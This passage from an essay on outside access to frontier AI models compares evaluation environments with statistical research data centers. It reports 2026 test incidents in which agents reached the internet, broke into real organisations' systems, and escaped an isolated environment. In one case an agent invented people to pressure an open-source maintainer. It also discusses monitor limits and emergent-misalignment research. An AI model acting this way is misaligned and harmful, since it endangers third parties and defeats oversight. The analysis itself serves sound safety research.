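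RAND thinks such a facility can be built now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes. But it says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers would struggle most with the fixed software, since they constantly write new code. The design is also for inference, which means running a finished model, so an outsider who wants to fine-tune one would need something else. The facility could probably host a standard set of tests on a very sensitive model.

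### A model can change and act

Researchers can run a thousand regressions on the import records in a research data center, but no query changes the records or makes them do anything.

Fine-tuning produces a different model, which may refuse fewer requests or contain more knowledge. Hurel and colleagues therefore separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to write to them, and they count changes to its safety controls as writing. The provider can manage this part of the problem by giving the researcher a copy, keeping the original elsewhere and deleting the copy when the study ends.

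Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software over many steps. In April 2026, UK AISI described a test in which its staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Research data centers have never had to guard against this, because the records they hold cannot gather information about the people studying them.

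Agents also weaken the approval step in remote execution. Dailymotion's staff could read the researchers' code and know roughly what it would do. The code that starts an agent may be short and harmless, while the agent writes the important commands after approval. Controls designed for people don't work on agents either. The Census Bureau vets its visitors and threatens them with prison, but a provider can't deter a model this way, and it can't vet the model in advance if the study is meant to test whether the model is trustworthy.

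### Why evaluators ask for fewer safeguards

Researchers often study a version of a model that its provider would never release to the public. An attacker might bypass the model's safeguards, or steal its weights and train the safeguards away, so the provider needs to know what the model can do without them.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, requires providers who sign it to give evaluation teams adequate access to their models. As appropriate, this includes the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model, which answers any request. Tests must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and tests of safeguards must cover deliberate attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. The same access rules apply to independent external evaluators.

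The chapter also requires providers to take account of the danger to model security when they give deeper access, and to use sandboxes to reduce the chance that a model copies itself out. Its definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by AI models as well as by people.

Providers were already doing some of this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested its models with and without safety mitigations. A panel of experts also tried biological scenarios on a helpful-only model.

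When a provider removes a model's safeguards, the surrounding environment has to provide the missing protection, as a research data center does for detailed records. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that their environments were not strict enough.

### The test incidents of summer 2026

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the public internet and gone beyond the intended limits while two outside organisations were testing them. Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

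UK AISI ran one of them and had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the providers' filters for hacking requests. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services and made part of its test environment reachable from the internet. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer,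 who refused the code.

UK AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the problem within about an hour. The agents never broke out of their sandbox, because the route to the internet was already open.

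Irregular, a company that tests models for several providers, ran the other exercise. OpenAI says this environment was supposed to be isolated and the models were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain, and a model broke into the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

Anthropic had already found the same fault. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports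 that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it.

The three Anthropic models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic sees some cause for optimism in this progression but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. A later result from UK AISI is less encouraging. In simulations in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

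In the Five Safes framework, these were failures of safe settings. UK AISI is the kind of trusted user that a vetting scheme is meant to admit, its project was legitimate, and nobody there tried to misuse anything, but the model under study could still have caused harm.

### What the testers and providers changed

UK AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, and its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Some instructions had led agents to conclude wrongly that they could succeed only by going beyond the rules. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

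Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. The company also plans a white paper on safer testing. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and when a test must stop.

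OpenAI made larger changes to its own research systems, partly because of a separate and more worrying incident it had disclosed in July. Several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation, designed so that one compromised component can't open a route to the internet by itself. It also describes wider monitoring, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

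### Whether isolation and monitoring are enough

The two incidents in OpenAI's August disclosure could be evidence that AI testers should copy research data centers more closely, at least for preventing incidents like these. Both depended on an open connection, which a Census Bureau lab has never had, and a properly checked wall between the test and the internet would have prevented them.

The Hugging Face incident shows the limit of that argument, because the models got out of an isolated environment. Controls that are adequate for an economist using a thin client may not contain an agent being tested on its skill at finding software flaws. UK AISI concluded that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

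Isolation can also spoil the measurement. UK AISI and Irregular both say that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do. As a compromise, a testing lab could keep approved tools on a local server, much as the Census Bureau loads outside datasets for its researchers. This would cover many downloads, but it wouldn't show how an agent behaves with access to the whole internet.

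Leaving the connection on makes monitoring much harder, because somebody has to work out which contacts with outside systems are acceptable, whereas in a sealed environment any such contact is a sign that something has gone wrong. Irregular points out that logs from a cyber test are full of attacks the model is supposed to carry out, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of its legitimate work. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and providers commonly want results within 48 to 72 hours.

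Even a good detector would struggle with those numbers. Imagine 100,000 runs, of which 10 go out of bounds, and a monitor that catches nine of the 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real ones. (The rate of 1 in 10,000 may not apply elsewhere. UK AISI's was 1 in 12, in a test with internet access switched on and some faulty instructions.)

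OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. That seems manageable for a provider with its own data centers. An outside evaluator may care more about who does the monitoring than about the computing it requires.

### Who gets to watch the evaluator

The EU chapter says providers must not undermine external tests by storing or analysing the inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. OpenAI says it has offered testers zero data retention where they needed it. Both practices help keep the provider from learning the questions and preparing the next model for them. But the monitoring OpenAI now uses internally examines a model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. If a provider ran the same system on an outside test, the provider would see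 most of the test and could learn of an embarrassing result before the evaluator had written it up.

Evaluators can do the monitoring themselves, which keeps their methods private. UK AISI monitored its own agents, which were active for about three days before the alarm. A smaller organisation would probably have fewer people for this. An independent third party could also do the monitoring. Anthropic and UK AISI were both arranging for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents, although such a review happens only after an incident.

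Monitoring network traffic is less intrusive than reading everything a model writes, and unusual traffic first alerted UK AISI. Traffic monitoring shows which outside systems an agent contacted without necessarily showing the evaluator's questions. But it would miss a model that gives dangerous help in plain text or misuses a permitted connection.

An enclave might allow closer monitoring without revealing the test. In the *Double Blind Evals* procedure, the enclave's host has one special privilege, which is to switch the enclave off, but a host that can't see the other side's material may not know when to do so. The two sides could agree to run a monitoring program inside the enclave that outputs only an alarm. This would keep the provider's detectors secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the provider. But someone would still have to decide whether an alarm was real, which would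 usually require reading what the model was doing. The evaluator would then have to reveal that part of the test or let the provider stop the run. In a cyber test, where legitimate actions look like attacks, this could happen many times a day.

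## Checking what leaves when the results themselves can be dangerous

Before researchers can take results out of a research data center, a reviewer checks whether each result reveals something about a data subject, and custodians have fairly exact rules for deciding this. A study of an AI model can produce results that are dangerous even though they reveal nothing about any person.

### How reviewers check a table

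The simplest rule sets a minimum count. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* puts the minimum at ten for researchers who use its linked records from British health studies. Suppose one of them wants to publish the number of people with a rare illness in four districts (the figures are invented):

| District | True count | One cell hidden | Two cells hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 41 | 41 | 41 |
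| East | 3 | * | * |
| South | 14 | 14 | * |
| West | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 |

East has three cases, so it fails. Hiding only that number doesn't help, because anyone can subtract the other districts from the total (120 − 41 − 14 − 62) and get three. The researcher therefore has to hide a second number, such as South's 14, even though it would have passed. Statisticians call this secondary suppression. With both numbers hidden, readers can work out only that East and South have 17 cases between them. UK LLC says one of its most common reasons for rejecting a request is that readers could recover a hidden number.

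Custodians set different minimums for how many contributors a figure must cover. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) starts at three. For results based on tax data, the minimum rises to 10 firms or homes for a state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code. Three is the usual minimum because, when a figure covers two firms, either one can subtract its own contribution and learn the other's.

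A cell can pass the minimum count and still let one firm closely estimate another's figure. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of an online handbook, gives the example of a cell totaling 100,000, with 50,000 from the largest firm and 49,000 from the second largest. The second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that the largest firm's is at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. Dominance rules are meant to prevent this. One version rejects a cell if the two largest firms contribute more than a set share of the total, which in this example is 99%. Another, the p% rule, requires the remaining firms' combined total to be at least p% of the largest firm's figure. If p were 10, the remaining firms here would need to total at least 5,000, but they total only 1,000. The Census Bureau applies the p% rule to data from 1992 onwards and keeps the value of p secret.

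Readers can also subtract figures in one table from figures in another. If a researcher publishes an estimate for all adults and then the same estimate for homeowners, readers may be able to work out the figure for adults who don't own homes, so the Census Bureau checks that implied group as well. Reviewers can't compare each result with every other publication. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* acknowledges this limit in its checks on research with English health records, and OpenSAFELY now makes researchers round counts as well as hide small ones. The Census Bureau also reviews program code, since a programmer's comment about dropping a few observations could reveal something about the sample.

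Like differential privacy, all these checks focus on the people or firms whose data went into a number. A bigger group usually hides each member better, so a researcher whose table fails a check can often fix it by merging districts or rounding the figures.

### What a model study produces

A single model study can produce different kinds of research artifact. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. An outside team studying this on a closed model would end up with six kinds of artifact: altered weights, training data, prompts, test questions, a method and a finding.

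The altered weights are probably the most dangerous file to let out. Anyone who took them could run, without monitoring, a frontier model trained to misbehave, possibly with its refusals gone. They are probably also the easiest file to keep in, because the provider can host the altered model and the team rarely needs its own copy.

Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 is the standard example of what can happen when researchers get their own copy of a model. In February, Meta offered the model's weights for download to researchers, whom it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Within days, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that June (Hawley 2023). They asked how it had vetted the researchers, what safeguards were meant to prevent a leak,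 and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead.

In terms of the Five Safes, Meta relied on safe people and had little control over settings or outputs. A statistics office that let approved economists take census records home would run the same risk. The leak is weaker evidence about harm. The senators worried about fraud and malware, but the uses of LLaMA they could cite so far were mild ones, such as automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that went offline after giving wrong and troubling answers.

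Training data often start outside the provider's systems. If the team wrote its examples on its own computers, the provider can refuse to run them, but somebody else could still use the same file to alter an open-weight model. Data generated inside the provider's systems can stay there, though withholding them may not hide everything about them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internal activity that indicate what the training was about. A team that releases the weights and withholds the data may therefore be making the mistake in the third column of the table, where readers can recover the one hidden cell.

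A prompt that gets dangerous instructions from a model with reduced safeguards may also work on the public version, and the model's replies contain those instructions. The provider can keep the transcripts on its servers, but it can do little to stop a researcher from remembering a two-line prompt.

Test questions about weapons can show a reader which steps matter. The evaluator's own computers or a hardware enclave would be a better place to keep them than the provider's ordinary systems, where they could end up in training data and contaminate the benchmark.

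The method is the procedure another team would follow. Hurel and colleagues list "capability reconstruction" among the risks of outside access, meaning that someone learns enough about a provider's training process to build a similar model. Building one would still take a lot of money and computing power. Using a method for making an existing model misbehave could take much less, perhaps only a model that anyone can download.

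The finding may be a single sentence, such as "this model gives expert help with a particular dangerous task", which could lead an attacker to that model. The provider can keep the team's files, but the researchers will still know the method and the finding when they leave.

The Census Bureau also has to worry about what researchers remember, so it bans them from putting remembered results in emails and binds them to secrecy for life. But nobody can memorise a million tax records, and if an economist leaks a firm's turnover, investigators have a specific number to trace. A safety researcher who has learned how to make models misbehave will draw on that knowledge in the next project, perhaps at another employer and perhaps without noticing. A provider could impose lifelong secrecy by contract, but it would struggle to tell a breach from someone else having the same idea.

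### A hazardous training set under the cell-count rule

Suppose the team asks to take out its training set of 6,000 invented conversations that teach a model to hide harmful intentions from its users. A reviewer from a statistical agency would check the file for information about real people and find none.

HBS's *Researcher Output Checking Guidelines* (2026), which cover health records in Northern Ireland, reject counts below ten and most zeros. But they accept a zero where no other value was possible, such as the number of COVID-19 vaccinations in 2018. A file of invented conversations meets that exception because it cannot contain any real patients. It also has no firms for a dominance rule to rank and no totals to subtract from, so it passes.

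A human reviewer would presumably ask why anyone wanted to export such a thing, but these rules would give them no reason to refuse. Replacing the rules with a screen for danger helps only up to a point. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

The cell-count rule would also block harmless results if a reviewer applied it literally. A team might report that the model failed four of its 500 arithmetic questions. The rule would block that result because four is below ten, even though the count reveals nothing private about anyone.

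### Why a general finding can be more dangerous

Statisticians combine records partly to make them safer to release, but combining examples from a model study can make them more dangerous. One transcript of a harmful answer shows that a model failed once. With 200 such transcripts, a researcher may be able to work out what the failures have in common, and a rule that predicts when models fail would be more useful to an attacker than any single transcript.

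Whether a result is safe to release depends on what the researcher does with the examples. Reporting that a model refused 94% of 5,000 requests is as safe as reporting a mean income, because the average discards the details of each case. If the researcher reports a method instead, it keeps the details that someone needs to repeat the result. Adding more cases makes an average less revealing about each one, but it can make a method more reliable.

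A finding can also move from closed models to open ones. Earlier work had used models with 32 billion weights to study emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with half a billion, which can run on an ordinary laptop. After that, restricting access to closed models could not contain the phenomenon.

Other findings may be harder to reproduce without the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is a predictable result of the training data. Its strength varied significantly with the format of the data, and they found no general "misalignment direction" in models' internal activity that carried over from one misaligned model to another. If they are right, someone who knows the headline result but lacks the data might get a much weaker effect, so withholding the data would offer some protection.

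A reviewer may not know in advance what kind of finding a study will produce. The Census Bureau asks applicants to forecast their results so that it can spot small groups early, and a provider might likewise ask them to forecast hazardous findings. But Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the original emergent misalignment result was published found it highly unexpected. A panel reviewing the proposal for that study might have seen a modest study of insecure code.

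### What researchers publish and what they hold back

Some recent studies of misalignment withhold very little. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) comes with all the data, code and prompts needed to reproduce it. Turner and colleagues present their altered models as tools for future research. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that the effect gives bad actors an easy way to misalign a model broadly. That warning could support either releasing or withholding such materials, since developers need to know about the weakness but attackers would also want to know about it.

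Providers have been more explicit about why they withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

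I would separate those two reasons, because they call for different reviewers.

 

When the U.S. Census Bureau approves a result, it confirms only that the result meets the disclosure rules, and the reviewer has little stake in whether the finding is flattering. When a provider reviews a study of its own model, a single deletion could protect both the public and the provider's reputation, and readers couldn't tell which was the reason for it.

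According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, but Anthropic redacted nothing and they kept all their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which six evaluators from METR have access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic cannot block them from publishing their conclusions. This makes it harder to suppress an embarrassing result, but someone still has to check reports for dangerous details.

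### The case for publishing

Most model studies produce nothing that needs this much care, and checking takes time. The Census Bureau tells researchers to allow at least six weeks for a typical release, and HBS allows itself up to 20 working days for final outputs. If every model result had to wait that long, some would come out after providers had replaced the models studied.

Publication also lets defenders act. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes inoculation prompting, a remedy for training examples that show a model cheating on coding tests. Developers add an instruction to the examples that asks for cheating, and the trained model doesn't learn to cheat. Other developers can use this remedy only because Anthropic published it, along with the problem it solves. Published results can also guide testing. Li and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data in the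 original model's internal representation drew out more bad behaviour after training. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, so a developer could use distance to decide which prompts to test first.

Wrongly refusing to release an output also does more harm in research on frontier AI models than at a research data center. The Census Bureau tries to avoid even the appearance of disclosure because people who distrust it may stop answering surveys. When it refuses a doubtful table, the public usually loses only that table. When an AI provider blocks a finding about a flaw in a widely used model, the flaw may remain, and an attacker may discover it independently.

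Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. An economist who doubts a result from a research data center can apply to use the same records, but someone who doubts a result about an altered model needs the weights, or the data and code to recreate them. Solaiman and colleagues point out that outsiders largely can't run code if they lack some of the libraries it uses. They add that people who run a model locally can keep using the same version, whereas a provider can change or retire a model it hosts.

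These arguments are strong for scores, explanations and defences, but weaker for a file that would let anyone run a dangerous model, because defenders can often learn what they need without everyone having a copy.

### Matching the remedy to the artifact

Hosting suits altered weights best. The provider keeps the altered model behind an interface and logs the requests other researchers send it. This would have prevented approved researchers from leaking LLaMA's weights, though users can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation. Hosting is less useful for replication than a download. Researchers can check how the altered model behaves, but they can look inside it only if the interface allows that, and they depend on the provider to keep it running.

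Staged release suits problems that somebody can fix. OpenAI used it for GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full model in November while it watched for misuse. Researchers could similarly tell the provider about a finding first and publish the details after a repair. This works for a faulty filter on a closed model, but less well for a method that succeeds on open-weight models. Nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded, so a delay only gives defenders time to prepare.

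Reviewing results by type could let the harmless majority leave quickly. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for people who work with confidential data, groups similar statistics together. For example, it treats histograms, count tables and pie charts as frequencies, so they need the same checks and can be fixed in the same ways. Checkers can clear some types without knowing anything about the data. An AI provider could likewise release overall scores quickly, keep model weights inside by default, and have someone who knows the subject review training data, prompts and transcripts.

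The form of a statistic largely determines what it can reveal about a person, but a training file's form is almost no guide to its danger. A file of bread recipes and a file of laboratory protocols may both be lists of questions and answers, so only a reader who understands the content can tell them apart.

Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, discuss the choice between rules-based checking, which applies fixed limits, and principles-based checking, which relies on reviewers' judgement. Many statisticians regard the principles-based approach as the gold standard, although some agencies fear that it is too onerous. With hazardous text, reviewers would have no good numerical rule to fall back on, so they would need expertise in the subject. Biologists already have some experience of reviewing research that others could misuse. But each added reviewer would be another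 person who knows the dangerous detail.

The Census Bureau has a more promising technique for findings. It lets researchers report only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. Review is usually faster because this reveals much less than the exact estimate would. An evaluator could similarly name the broad field in which a model gave dangerous help and say how strong the evidence was, while leaving out the prompts and the procedure.

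Readers would have to take more on trust, so independent researchers should be able to examine the full evidence inside the secure environment. The Census Bureau's internal technical reports could be a template for the restricted version. Nobody has settled who would write such a report about a frontier model or who could read it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there were no standards for how evaluators working inside AI companies should report their findings.

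## Who pays when every experiment uses scarce computing power

Most of the cost of a research data center comes before the first researcher arrives, from building the rooms and servers, preparing the records and hiring staff. After that, one more regression costs almost nothing to run. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) puts the infrastructure for an enclave holding a large online platform's data at $2–5 million, which it labels its own scenario estimate. If a $5 million enclave lasted five years and hosted 200 projects a year (both numbers are invented), each project's share of the infrastructure cost would be $5,000. Staff would still have to vet each project and check its results, but the projects would hardly compete for computing power.

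Companies can charge researchers high prices for access even when it costs little to provide. Burnat and Davidson describe how X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its API in 2023 and introduced prices of up to $5,000 a month. Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 requests, or about $12,000 a year for a typical research project.

Studying an AI model requires accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run such models, and the provider has other uses for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. An outside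 researcher who had asked for those chips would have competed with OpenAI's own staff.

### The arithmetic of one fine-tuning run

A common rule of thumb for the amount of calculation in training is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for any one token, so only these active weights count.

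Suppose a model with 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, is trained on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. The training takes 6 × 32 billion × 10 million, or about 1.9 × 10^18, operations. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in 80 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the computation would cost $4.

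The trouble is that one accelerator can't hold the model. All the weights have to be in memory, including the inactive ones, and at 2 bytes each they fill 2 terabytes (TB). Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 for the weight
- 2 for its proposed correction
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for two running averages that steady the corrections

The total is 16 TB, which would fill the 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory on each of 200 H100 chips, leaving no room for the text the model is processing. Those 200 chips could in theory do the calculation in 24 seconds. Loading the model and checking the setup would take far longer, and reserving the chips for a day would cost $14,400 at the same assumed price.

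Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) reduces the problem. As Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* explains, it freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones. Suppose the add-on has 5 billion weights, or 0.5% of the model:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.9 × 10^18 | about 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Calculation time at one accelerator's speed | 80 minutes | about 53 minutes |
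| Memory for weights and training | 16 TB | 2.08 TB |
| 80 GB chips needed to hold that | 200 | 26 |

The add-on cuts memory use by 87% but computation by only about a third, because the computer still has to run every token through the frozen model.

Several studies can also share the frozen copy. The Decoder reports that Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, uses LoRA to run different training jobs on the same hardware. Ten studies of the model above would together need about 2.8 TB, compared with 160 TB for ten separate full fine-tuning runs. Each finished add-on would be a file of about 10 GB, so a provider could keep hundreds of altered models for later researchers without storing a full copy of each.

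LoRA won't suit every study. Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker, found that a well-configured LoRA add-on can rival full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. An attacker who had stolen the weights could use full fine-tuning and a large dataset, so an evaluator trying to match that attacker might need to do the same.

### Where the larger bills come from

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model therefore has to write most of its own training data. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, and repeats the process five times, for a total of 1.6 billion tokens. Each token takes about 2 operations per active weight to write and 6 to train on, so the study needs about 4.1 × 10^20 operations, more than 200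 times as many as the simple fine-tuning run. One accelerator would take about 12 days. The real time would be longer, since chips usually work less efficiently when a model is writing.

Market prices support the same conclusion. LLM Reference lists Tinker's price for Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, as $1.87 per million tokens read and $4.68 per million written. At that rate, writing 1.6 billion tokens would cost about $7,500, before any charge for training.

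Long agent runs add up in a different way, because an agent may reread much of its history at every step. An agent that takes 200 steps and reads 50,000 tokens at each one gets through 10 million tokens, which would cost about $19 at the Inkling price. A hundred such runs are affordable. But the review in which Anthropic found its three security incidents covered 141,006 test runs, and if all of them had been this long, they would have cost about $2.7 million. That falls within Burnat and Davidson's estimate for an entire platform enclave. (Many of the real runs were probably shorter, and providers often charge less for text a model has already read.)

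Controls such as enclaves and monitoring raise the bill further. Tinfoil has reported the overhead of its enclaves, and OpenAI has estimated the overhead of its monitoring. If both figures held for an outside study, and the monitoring also ran inside the enclave, together they would add roughly 60% to the bill.

Outside access also requires engineering, because providers write their training software for their own employees. Somebody has to give outsiders a usable interface, keep their jobs separate from everything else and repair what breaks. At a hypothetical $25,000 a month each, two engineers would cost $50,000 for one month of this work, more than three days' rent on the 200 chips. But later studies can reuse most of what they build, so engineering is more like the fixed cost of a data center. This favours one shared program over a separate arrangement for every research team.

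Some AI safety researchers expect providers to do much of this engineering anyway. As models become more capable, a company may not want to have to trust every employee. It would then want internal fine-tuning tools that leak little and resist misuse, which would also be safer and cheaper to offer to outsiders.

The computing cost is therefore a weak reason to refuse a small fine-tuning study, especially if LoRA is good enough for the study, but a better reason to refuse or charge for reinforcement learning and thousands of agent runs.

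### What insiders spend and outsiders receive

OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and its researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million.

These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the company's own cost is presumably lower. They cover agents that help with research, for example by writing code, but not the chips used to train experimental models. "Researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures are still a useful guide to how much AI help an outsider would need to work at the same pace.

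Outside researchers get much smaller budgets from the main credit programs. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program as giving $1,000 in credits, "sometimes more". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the same usual amount. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000, valid for 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to deliver the credits. A researcher who just misses a review could therefore wait about four months for credits that would cover less than two days of the median insider's usage.

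A few programs are more generous. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) describes a four-month fellowship with about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic has also offered economists $5,000 in credits plus $10,000–50,000 in research funding, though applications are currently closed. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

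| Support | Amount | Working days at $600 | Working days at $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher credits | Up to $1,000 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Anthropic safety researcher credits | Usually $1,000 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Anthropic credits for economists | $5,000 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Thinking Machines Lab safety grant | Up to $50,000 | 83 | 7 |
| Anthropic safety fellowship, four months | About $60,000 | 100 | 9 |

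Anthropic's fellows have a budget of $15,000 a month, or about $700 per working day, which is roughly what OpenAI's median researcher has. They also receive a stipend and a mentor from Anthropic's research team. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a similar program that OpenAI has started, which lasts six months and provides stipends, model access and technical support. A researcher can get a realistic budget by joining a provider's program, but probably not by applying for its standard credits.

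Much of the money helps people use AI models but does little for people who want to study the models themselves. The largest scheme, a $250 million OpenAI initiative for science, includes free access to advanced ChatGPT features for 100,000 researchers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists*, 2026). OpenAI's $1,000 credits work only on publicly available models, and Anthropic said in 2025 that its credit program for safety researchers could not include nonpublic or experimental ones. Raising the credits to $100,000 would buy more prompts, but not access to a model with reduced safeguards or to a model's internal activity.

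### When a commercial fine-tuning service closes

For several years, researchers could buy one kind of deep access. OpenAI sold fine-tuning to any customer, mainly so that businesses could adapt its models to their own tasks. In the 2025 study that first reported emergent misalignment, researchers used this service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Customers never received the altered weights, but they could train a closed model and study how its behaviour changed. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute counted OpenAI's public service for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as deep access for safety researchers.

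OpenAI is now closing its self-serve platform in stages, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new ones.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to create new ones either.

Customers can keep using an existing fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI set the retirement date at 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, among others.

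This hurts newcomers most. A university group that thought of its first fine-tuning study in June 2026 was already too late. The closure also makes old results harder to check, because a second team can't query the retired models or train replacements. Even active customers had only eight months between the announcement and the last day for new jobs. The Census Bureau's sample import study takes five years, and nobody could plan a project that long around a product that might close halfway through.

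OpenAI could still arrange fine-tuning for chosen partners. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists OpenAI's deep access as reserved for "independent and trusted third party assessments". This arrangement gives the company more control over dangerous training jobs than a public service would, but a researcher with money and an odd idea has to persuade the company first.

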